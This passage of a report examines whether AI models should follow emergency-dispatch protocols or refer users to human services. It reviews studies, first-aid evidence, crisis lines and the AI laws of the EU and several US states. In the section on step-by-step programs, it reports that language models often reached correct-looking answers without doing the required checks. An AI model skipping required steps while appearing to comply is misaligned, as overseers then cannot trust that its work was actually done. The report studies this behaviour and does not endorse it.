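The researchers gave the same information to two general-purpose language models, Qwen3-32B and MedGemma-27B. Even at the last stage, Qwen3-32B was right only 33.29% of the time and MedGemma-27B only 28.84%. Both heavily favoured broad "general" and "medical" protocols, and chose airway protocols only about half as often as the purpose-built model. Both are mid-sized models that anyone can download, and neither was trained specifically for this task, so the strongest current assistants might do considerably better.

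This test was much harder than Liu and colleagues' test of chart selection. The researchers made all 82 protocols equally common, whereas a single protocol accounts for more than half of cases in ordinary American records. The models also worked from coded records instead of a conversation. An assistant choosing among a few emergency protocols should do much better than 21%, but probably worse than the 85% that Liu and colleagues measured with statements written from the charts.

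At each stage, extra information also changed the first choice from correct to incorrect in between 2.7% and 5.8% of cases, although the right protocol usually stayed in the top three. A system therefore shouldn't settle on one protocol after the user's first sentence, or discard the alternatives as soon as a new fact arrives.

*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to play a 911 caller and another to play the dispatcher. After each turn, a classifier assigns the call to one of 32 complaints, or records that there isn't enough information yet. The system then adds the instructions for that complaint to the dispatcher's prompt, so the protocol can change during the call.

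Four physicians rated 100 of these simulated calls. The AI dispatcher contacted the right services in 94% of them, gave advice in 91% and told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97%. The physicians mostly rated the advice as helpful, but they were less satisfied with the number of questions, rating it merely acceptable in 37% of cases. In the failures, the researchers found that the dispatcher sometimes asked too many questions or settled on the wrong complaint too early, even though it could revise that choice at every turn.

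These results show that a model given a protocol can produce a plausible emergency call. The physicians answered general questions about each call and didn't check it step by step, so it's unclear how closely the model followed the protocol. The protocol's contribution is also unknown, because no AI dispatcher was tested without one.

### Putting the steps in a program

The best recent comparison of a prompt with a program comes from business procedures. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, gave four models the same written procedures, either in full in the prompt or through a program that released one step and waited for the model to report a result before releasing the next. The 13 kinds of task included classifying dangerous goods, checking the identity of business customers and taking in new patients.

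| Model | Followed the procedure: whole prompt | Followed the procedure: step by step | Correct and followed it: whole prompt | Correct and followed it: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 61.0% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 78.6% | 79.0% |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 84.8% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 85.5% | 83.8% |

The program helped the smallest model most, which suggests that this model had trouble keeping track of a long procedure. The other three models didn't clearly become more accurate. If you count every correct answer, including those reached without following the procedure, their accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points.

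The test for whether a model followed the procedure was lenient, because the model needed to use only half of the tools the procedure called for. When Schabert and Peters required every tool, the program slightly lowered the scores of the two most accurate models, GLM 5 from 87% to 84% and Kimi K2.5 from 89% to 83%. They warn that their data don't reliably show which tools each task needed, so we can't tell from either measure whether the program made capable models more thorough.

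The program's clearer benefit was that models guessed less. When the whole procedure for checking business customers was in the prompt, each model reached between 31% and 49% of its correct answers without doing the required checks, which someone looking only at the final answers would have missed. With the program, this share fell to between 0% and 8%.

The same thing could easily happen with poisoning. Specialists kept 740 of the 800 patients in Chary and colleagues' comparison at home, so a chatbot that told everyone to stay at home would have agreed with the specialists 92.5% of the time without asking any questions. It would also have told the other 60 to stay at home. A test of an assistant on poisoning should therefore check whether its advice was right and whether it asked for the dose and the child's weight.

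Giving the model one step at a time worked badly for some procedures with many branches. On one that involved classifying videos, accuracy fell by an average of 21.6 points, which Schabert and Peters attribute to the model's inability to look ahead. Emergency protocols also branch, but this program left the model to handle the branches within each step, whereas a flowchart system like Liu and colleagues' uses each answer to choose the next question. The result is therefore stronger evidence against cutting a branching protocol into a simple list than against using programs in general.

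A program can also make a model faithfully follow a bad procedure. One customer-service procedure had the model consider passing a case to a supervisor before checking whether the problem was already solved, so it passed on cases it should have closed. The step-by-step log showed where this happened, and another AI model reordered the steps in under a minute. In a warehouse task that the researchers excluded, a tool was faulty, so correctly following the procedure gave the wrong answer in 41% of cases. Models with more freedom did better by ignoring the tool. The old advice to wait in a sinking car was dangerous in the same way, because the call-takers who followed it most closely would have done the most harm.

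How the procedure was written mattered more than how it was given to the model, at least for DeepSeek V3.2. The model's accuracy rose from 61% to 83% when the researchers rewrote the procedures to specify what it must do, which tool to use, what thresholds to apply and how to handle unusual cases. In earlier trials, adding words like "must" and "should" without these details had almost no effect. A developer with a vague emergency protocol should probably clarify it before building a program around it.

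A program can instead block only the actions that the rules forbid and leave the rest to the model. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) tested this in seven areas of customer service, including banking and healthcare. When the program enforced the rules, results in each area varied by at most 0.4 percentage points between trials, compared with 2 to 4 points when the model had the rules in its prompt or a second model checked its actions.

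In an emergency, such a program could stop an assistant from advising a parent to keep a child at home before it knew the child's weight and the dose. The assistant could otherwise talk to the parent as it saw fit, which should appeal to people who favour judgement but want some firm limits. But blocking bad advice doesn't ensure that the parent gets good advice, or any at all. In one of the customer-service areas, the model could have tried again after the program blocked it, but didn't.

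Neither study involved emergencies or frightened users, and the four models in Schabert and Peters's comparison are much less capable than the best current assistants. Still, even the most capable of the four sometimes answered without doing the required checks, so a developer shouldn't assume that a strong model will carry out a protocol just because the prompt contains one.

### Scoring the calls

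Checking recorded calls against the protocol by hand is slow. *LogiDebrief* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Nashville, reviewing one call and filling in the form takes 11.5 minutes on average, and staff review only 3.32% of calls. The researchers, some of whom work for the city's emergency communications department, built an AI system to help review calls.

They first worked with the department's reviewers to turn its manuals into 2,215 requirements, each with the conditions for applying it. For example, a call-taker should tell the caller not to raise a bitten limb if the bite came from a snake, but to raise it for other animal bites. A language model answers small questions about the transcript, such as whether the caller mentioned a snake and whether the call-taker gave the warning. Logical rules then combine the answers to fill in the form.

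The division of labour made a large difference. The researchers scored each method on 1,244 real calls using the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false items and has a maximum of 100.

| Method, using GPT-4o | Score on individual conditional items | Score on the whole form |
|---|---|---|
| Form alone | 53 | 11 |
| With retrieval from the manuals | 58 | 17 |
| With retrieval, worked examples and reasoning steps | 88 | 59 |
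| With logical rules | 94 | 94 |

A score of 88 on individual items fell to 59 on the whole form, because one wrong item makes the whole form count as wrong. The version with logical rules scored almost the same on both measures, which suggests that its mistakes were concentrated in a few calls. It might, for instance, have misidentified the type of call and then applied the wrong requirements throughout. The rules didn't make up for a weak model, though. Using them with the small model Llama 3.2, the system scored 59 on the whole form.

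The department tried the system for four weeks between November 2024 and January 2025. Chen and colleagues estimate that it saved about 312 working hours on 1,701 calls. But people had also reviewed 1,244 of those calls, so the system added reviews of only 457. By the researchers' timings, reviewing those 457 by hand would have taken about 84 hours longer than using the system. The department would save the larger amount if staff trusted the system enough to stop checking its reviews.

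A company could use the same method on its assistant's emergency conversations. This would be easier than checking phone calls, since the conversations are already in writing, and the company could check all of them instead of 3%. But the method needs written requirements, which an assistant without a protocol doesn't have. The method also doesn't show whether the patient survived, so the company would have to find that out from the user or a hospital.

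People who rely on an AI system may not be able to check how well it works. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) describes a visit to an American 911 centre that uses automatic translation for text messages. The supplier had given the staff who managed the tool no evaluation data or quality assurance, and no human translator reviewed the messages, either at the time or afterwards. If a 911 centre can't find out how well its own tool works, a member of the public is unlikely to find out how often a chatbot skips a question about breathing.

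Having a person monitor the assistant live would help less than it might seem. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians about AI, and many of the clinicians' worries were about its reliability, legal problems and the loss of professional autonomy. The researchers also cite evidence that people passively monitoring an automated system notice its failures more slowly than people doing the task themselves. A nurse watching hundreds of mostly harmless chats could easily miss one in which the assistant treated "sort of" as a yes.

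### Who would write and approve the protocol

A doctor would need to approve an assistant's protocol, and somebody would need to keep it up to date. The National Association of EMS Physicians wants a physician to be responsible for each dispatch centre's medical work, but a chatbot answers people in thousands of places with different emergency numbers and ambulance services. A company would probably need one medical team for the common steps and local advisers for the rest. It would also need to act faster than the MPDS academy, where a committee took about three years to produce a new protocol for sinking cars.

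Developers can't simply copy MPDS. In *Realizing AI's Potential While Respecting Intellectual Property Rights*, a joint statement of 18 June 2025, the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch and Priority Dispatch, the company that distributes the system, prohibited AI companies from using their material without a formal licence. They said some might already be doing so. The ban covers the protocols, the ProQA software that guides call-takers and the AQUA software used to score them. It applies to dispatch centres that use an AI service as well as to the companies selling it.

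The academies have a commercial interest in this, but they also have a reasonable safety argument. An unlicensed copy might leave out a step or miss later corrections, and callers would have no way of knowing. But outsiders can't freely use the best-known protocol to build or score an assistant. The statement even covers the protocols' "apparent logic". It is unclear how far a court would uphold that, because copyright generally protects how a method is written down, not the method itself.

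An AI company could also afford to write its own protocol, as King County and Los Angeles did, or to adapt public material, as Li and colleagues did when they based their simulated dispatcher on a US government national curriculum. The company would then be responsible for the content, which may be one reason to prefer relying on the model's judgement.

Utah has tried one way of phasing out human review as evidence builds. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

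These numbers are enough to catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If the first 100 prescriptions contained no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 without one, it could be about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne cream, but the same error rate in cardiac arrests would be much more serious.

The first stage also wouldn't work in an emergency, because a physician can't approve each answer while a patient isn't breathing. But a physician can approve a protocol months earlier, test it on simulated users, and review real conversations afterwards. Fixed steps have a considerable advantage over case-by-case reasoning here, because they give the physician something definite to approve. The physician would still have to check that the assistant starts the protocol when it should.

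### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes some emergency systems as "high-risk", which permits them but imposes extra duties, including record-keeping and human oversight. According to *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), the category includes AI intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", to dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, and to triage emergency patients. Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts would probably count if the service introduced them now, because the model assesses emergency calls.

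A general assistant is harder to classify. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which its provider must describe clearly. A company that offers a chatbot for writing, coding and general questions can argue that it didn't intend the chatbot for emergency triage, even if people use it that way. That argument looks fairly strong under the wording of the Act. It would be weaker for a product promoted as a way to find out whether you need an ambulance.

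This could discourage companies from building emergency protocols into their assistants. A company that takes the care to build and advertise one may bring its assistant into the high-risk category and face stricter duties, while a competitor whose assistant improvises may avoid them. Regulators could prevent this by making clear that basic emergency instructions don't turn a general assistant into a triage system, or by looking at how people use assistants.

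Guidance from the European Commission may settle some of this. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, published in May 2026, include a section on emergency calls and dispatch. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The draft isn't binding, but national authorities are likely to consult it when they decide which systems to treat as high-risk.

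The duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to emergency-call and triage systems from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed this to 2 December 2027. AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, so an assistant that counted as a medical device could face the later deadline even if it handled emergencies.

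One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, so a standard would help a developer who is unsure how to test an emergency protocol. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how companies manage quality, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it has since updated.

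## Is telling the user to call for help enough?

Even an assistant that follows a protocol well usually has no link to a dispatch centre, so a person has to make the call. Any time the user spends chatting with the assistant first delays the crew.

The assistant may also lack the user's location and so give the wrong emergency number, as one did in Bean and colleagues' trial. A text chatbot can't hear breathing, though a voice assistant perhaps could if the son held the phone near his father's mouth. A chatbot normally can't ring back, as a poison specialist does, to ask whether a toddler has started vomiting, so it has to wait for the parents to write again.

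Developers could fix some of this by giving an assistant the phone's location or letting it send a follow-up message. Connecting it to ambulance dispatch would be much harder, because thousands of emergency services would have to agree to accept its calls, including false alarms.

### When calling comes first

Calling normally comes first because the crew's journey takes longer than anything else, and the ambulance will set off sooner if the son calls right away.

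In some emergencies, there is no time to call for help before escaping. People in a sinking car, or in a house filling with smoke or gas, should get out before they phone anyone. An assistant should therefore tell them to get out first and to call 911 afterward.

The collapsed father needs the call and the compressions at almost the same time. If someone else is in the house, one person can call while the other does compressions. If the son is alone, he can call, switch to speakerphone and put the phone on the floor beside him. But he is probably typing to the assistant on that same phone. Once he calls, the call screen will cover the chat, and he can't read and do compressions at once anyway. The assistant should therefore put everything it has to tell him in the short message that tells him to call. Once a call-taker answers, he should follow their instructions, because they can hear what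 is going on.

### What telephone CPR adds to an ambulance

The hand-over view leaves first aid to the call-taker, so it matters how much the call-taker's instructions help. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Dispatcher-Assisted CPR* (Nikolaou, Dainty and colleagues, 2019) covered 33 studies and 544,037 cardiac arrests. It found that, after adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of leaving hospital alive were 1.33 times as high with telephone CPR as without it (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.66). If 10 in 100 patients would survive with an ambulance alone, about 13 would survive with instructions as well (10.6 to 15.6 across the confidence interval).

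The evidence for this is weak. None of the 33 studies was a randomised trial, only one had a low risk of bias, and the 1.33 comes from a single study. The pooled unadjusted results showed no significant gain in survival. Some studies compared a service before and after it introduced instructions, while others compared patients within one service who got instructions with those who didn't. A call-taker may be unable to give instructions because the caller has left the room or is hysterical, and those patients might do worse regardless of instructions.

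*Impact of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation on neurologically intact survival* (Eberhard, Linderoth and colleagues, 2021) compared rates of survival without serious brain damage. In the four studies that measured this at hospital discharge, the median was 7.0% when bystanders did CPR on a call-taker's instructions and 4.4% when nobody did CPR before the crew arrived. In three other studies, which measured it after a month, the difference was much smaller (3.1% against 2.5%). In both sets, patients did best when bystanders started CPR on their own (7.5% and 5.7%), probably because those bystanders started sooner and many had training.

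These figures are for patients who received CPR, and instructions don't always lead to it. In five studies that Eberhard and colleagues reviewed, a median of 70% of attempts at instruction led to bystander CPR, and the call-taker's wording affects how many callers agree. If instructions produce CPR 70% of the time and CPR adds 2.6 percentage points, giving instructions saves about 1.8 patients per 100. With the one-month figures, it saves 0.4. Either benefit would be worth having, since talking to a caller already on the line takes few extra resources.

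A user who rings 911 gets this benefit from the call-taker if the centre gives instructions. The assistant's instructions can add something only before the call-taker's begin. Eberhard and colleagues report that the chance of survival falls by 7–10% for each minute without CPR or a defibrillator, but by 3–4% a minute with CPR. If these are percentages of the remaining chance, a patient with a 12% chance loses about one percentage point in the first minute without CPR and a little under half a point with it. Starting compressions a minute earlier would then raise the chance of survival by 0.5–0.7 percentage points, somewhat less than the earlier estimate of one point a minute from Swedish survival figures.

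A long answer could easily cancel that gain. If the son spends a minute reading before acting, the compressions and the ambulance both start a minute late, and his father loses the full point. A page of first aid can therefore do more harm than the small benefit of one good sentence about pushing hard and fast on the chest.

### Chatbots as first-aid instructors

*Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a systematic review, describes several tests in which older chatbots gave poor instructions. Birkun tested Microsoft's Bing chatbot in the role of a call-taker. It failed to ask for the address in 5 of 10 runs when the bystander wasn't sure whether the victim was breathing. That would be a serious failure for a real call-taker. A chatbot that can't send help has little use for the address, but it could tell the user to have it ready.

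Birkun and Gautam also asked the Bing chatbot about first aid for a heart attack. It often left out important steps, and it gave incorrect advice in 5 of 20 answers for users in the United States and 9 of 20 for users in India. The answers for American users needed the reading level of a final-year school pupil, which is high for someone reading in an emergency.

In another test in the review, Scquizzato and colleagues had people rate ChatGPT-3.5's answers about cardiac arrest. Laypeople gave them 4.6 out of 5 overall and professionals 4.0, and the answers about how to do CPR scored lower than the rest. So the people who would rely on the instructions were less able to see their flaws. Companies have since replaced these models several times, and current assistants should do much better on the content, though they could still be too wordy.

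*HandsOnAid* (2026) tests a first-aid model for people without a network, such as earthquake survivors or sailors out of range. The model is a version of Gemma 2B, which is small enough to run on a phone, trained further on 5,550 first-aid questions and answers. Other AI models graded its answers from 0 to 5. The training raised the average score from 1.26 to 2.34, and the best version, which also looked up a similar example before answering, averaged 2.51. A medical professional who graded 40 of the answers gave similar scores.

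A model that scores half marks could easily tell someone to move a person with a broken neck. Such errors are also a problem for the hand-over view, because people who can't ring for help often can't reach a powerful assistant either. For them, fixed instructions checked by a doctor and stored on the phone may well be safer than anything a small model writes. None of these tests had a person carry out the instructions, so they don't show how well anyone would have done chest compressions.

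### Whether people follow the advice

Telling the user to call for help works only if the user then calls. The closest evidence comes from poison centres. An Israeli centre phoned back 1,762 callers within two weeks of their call about a child under six and asked what they had done. Overall, 93.5% had followed the centre's advice.

That average is high mainly because the centre told 82% of callers to stay at home, and 98% of those did. Of the 137 it sent to an emergency department, 79% went, and of those it sent to a community clinic, 62% did. Handing over consists only of advice to go somewhere else, and between a fifth and two-fifths of the callers who got that advice didn't follow it.

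The families who stayed away from the emergency department matter most. Some of their children were surely fine, because poison centres send people to hospital as a precaution. But if a child has swallowed too much paracetamol and her parents wait until morning to see how she is, she may get the antidote too late. Callers were most likely to ignore the advice when they rang during the night shift, when clinics are shut and a sleeping sibling can make it hard to leave the house.

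Chatbot users may follow such advice less often than these callers. The parents in the survey had already called, and a trained person had spoken to them about their own child. Someone who asks an assistant first may be trying to avoid calling anyone. The assistant may also refer a mother to a poison centre, which then sends her to hospital. If 79% of people followed each referral, only 62% would reach the hospital.

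The way poison control staff talk to callers seems to affect whether they follow advice. *Poison control center communication and impact on patient adherence* (2008), a preliminary study, compared recordings of calls in which people did and didn't follow the advice. Callers were more likely to follow it when a larger share of what staff said treated them as partners, and less likely when the patient was older. These are only correlations, and staff may find it easier to talk like partners with callers who are already agreeable. Still, an assistant that asks "Can you get to the hospital now?" may learn that the user's car is being repaired, which it would not learn by repeating that the user should go.

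### When most alarms are false

Emergencies are rare among the messages an assistant receives, so if it told people to get help whenever a message looked worrying, most of its warnings would be false alarms, even if it were good at detecting real ones.

Suppose 1 message in 100 describes an emergency, and a detector catches 90% of emergencies but wrongly flags 5% of other messages. Out of 100,000 messages, 1,000 are emergencies and the detector catches 900. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so about 85% of its 5,850 alarms are false. That share depends heavily on how common emergencies are and how often the detector flags a harmless message.

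| Emergencies | Harmless messages flagged | Emergencies caught per 100,000 messages | False alarms per 100,000 messages | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 85% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 900 | 990 | 52% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 90 | 999 | 92% |

One in 100 might suit a product that people use only for health questions, but even 1 in 1,000 may be too high for a general assistant, which mostly gets requests about emails and homework.

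There is little direct evidence on how false alarms affect chatbot users. Copenhagen's call-takers, whose alerts were false about as often, seem to have ignored many of the true ones. A user who asks about headaches and has been told ten times to go to an emergency department may well skip that line the eleventh time. He might also learn to leave out the words that set off the warning, which would give the assistant less information when something was really wrong.

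Other users would follow the assistant's advice. If one in ten of the false alarms in the first row led to an emergency department visit, the 495 visits would cost about $660,000 at the price RAND uses, or about $730 for each of the 900 emergencies caught. That would be good value if most of those 900 people wouldn't otherwise have sought help, but not if nearly all of them were about to call anyway.

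A question does less damage than an alarm when the detector is wrong. Suppose the assistant first asks something like "Is he awake?" and the answers rule out 90% of the false alarms but also wrongly dismiss 5% of the real emergencies. In the first row, 855 emergencies and 495 false alarms would remain, so only 37% of the alarms would be false. However, asking first would also mean 45 more missed emergencies and a short delay for everyone else. That seems acceptable for a vague headache but is not for a man who has collapsed and isn't breathing.

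### What crisis lines do for suicidal callers

Assistants most readily refer a user to human help when the user mentions suicide, although ChatGPT Health's crisis banner appeared inconsistently in Ramaswamy's test. A chatbot can't send an ambulance, but that usually matters less here because a crisis line mostly offers conversation, which a chatbot can also provide. The case for referral therefore depends on whether the people who answer crisis lines are good at these conversations.

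Researchers who monitored 2,611 calls to 14 American centres found wide variation. Helpers did not systematically assess the caller's risk of suicide. Some calls may have saved lives, but a few responses were unacceptable. Among the 1,431 crisis calls, results were better when helpers showed empathy and respect, made good contact with the caller and worked with them on the problem. Active listening, where the helper mainly reflects back what the caller says, was not linked to better results. Later research on telephone and chat counselling has linked both styles to short-term benefits, so it's unclear which is better.

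Skipping the risk questions is like a call-taker failing to ask about breathing. Asking whether someone is thinking of killing himself is too important to depend on the helper's sense of how the call is going, and a kind helper may be the most reluctant to ask. The finding about active listening may also apply to chatbots, since one could reflect a user's feelings back to him for an hour without ever helping him plan how to stay safe that night.

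The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, which linked local centres through one number from January 2005, responded to the uneven quality by setting standards for assessing risk. Joiner et al. (2007) explain the research behind the standards and how a worker should weigh the parts of an assessment against one another. The standards are closer to King County's criteria than to a script, because the worker has to cover certain topics and then judge the overall risk.

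Callers rate the service, now called the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, highly. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) reports interviews with 437 adults who had called while suicidal in 2020 and 2021. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. The interviewers could reach only people who were alive and willing to talk, so the true figures are probably lower, but even half the second figure would be a large effect for a phone call.

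Other studies had similar results. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007) assessed 1,617 callers who were in crisis but not suicidal. Their distress fell during the call and kept falling over the next few weeks among the half whom the researchers managed to follow up.

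People tend to ring at their worst moment, though, and many would have felt somewhat better a few hours later without ringing. Ruling this out would take a comparison group of people in crisis who didn't get to speak to anyone, which few researchers would be willing to set up. So the evidence suggests that crisis lines help but doesn't show how much. It also doesn't show that they help more than a good chatbot would, because these studies didn't compare the two.

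Unlike a chatbot, a crisis line can send someone to the caller's door. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) examined 491 calls in which the helper thought the caller was at imminent risk of suicide. Helpers got callers to help keep themselves safe on 76.4% of these calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation on 24.6%.

### What the companion-chatbot laws require

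Several American states now require a hand-over by law. *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* bars a company from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The company must publish the details on its website, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

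The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. A general assistant that remembers its users and chats about their lives could well fall under the definition, even if its maker sells it for writing and coding.

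New York's rule is similar. It requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a notice referring the user to 988 or another crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). It took effect on 5 November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

Both states have since added rules for children. California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. Its main requirements include crisis protocols, risk assessments, parental controls and independent audits (Xinhua, *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots*, 2026). Companies must also take measures to prevent chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional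 support. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Many adults may therefore get the children's version.

New York's newer law, which takes effect on 1 January, goes beyond crisis referrals and regulates how chatbots behave with under-18s. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), it bans messages that encourage secrecy or suggest that the chatbot is a real person with emotions. The secrecy rule could matter in a crisis, because a teenager's parents are the people most able to step in, and they can't if he hides his plans from them.

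The laws require one step of a protocol, detection and referral, but the California and New York texts don't require the chatbot to ask whether the user has a plan or is alone. They also encourage false alarms, since missing a suicidal message can lead to a lawsuit and showing an unnecessary notice carries no penalty. From July 2027, Californian operators must report how many referral notices they issued in the previous year. That total could be inflated by messages like "this homework is killing me", and it won't show how many of the users were suicidal, how many called for help, or how many suicidal users the detector missed.

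### People who won't or can't call

A referral helps only if the person acts on it, and even people who have already called a crisis line don't always accept one. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of 646 calls to the US crisis line for veterans, in which 16% ended with the problem unresolved or the caller declining a referral.

A suicidal person may avoid calling because he believes that any call will bring the police. The 24.6% figure for sending help without the caller's cooperation applies only to the calls that helpers considered most dangerous. An assistant could truthfully tell him that this mostly happens when the helper thinks he is in immediate danger, which might persuade him to call, but it shouldn't promise that nobody will come.

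Others can't speak safely or at all. A woman whose violent partner is in the next room may be able to type but not talk, and a deaf user may find a voice line useless. A text line helps some of them, and laws in California and New York both mention one. But the assistant has to pick a service that is available where the user is, in a language the user knows. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* offers a way to score apps on this. One of its seven areas covers location and language, and another covers the hotlines themselves. A company could use it to check its assistant's referrals in each country.

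Repeating the number is a poor answer to a user who has seen it and refuses to call. It signals to him that the conversation is over, when he may have nobody else to talk to. Asking why he won't call could reveal an obstacle that he could get around by using a text line or turning to a friend in the same building. However, a chatbot that is pleasant to talk to may become the reason he never speaks to a person, which is the sort of reliance that Adam's Law is meant to prevent in children.

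All 12 state laws compared in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) require companies to detect suicidal messages and refer the user to crisis resources, but only Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a way to escalate repeated or severe cases. Oregon's law, which takes effect in 2027, specifically covers users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after getting those resources. The company must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what additional intervention its chatbot then provides, so showing the same banner again would probably not be enough.
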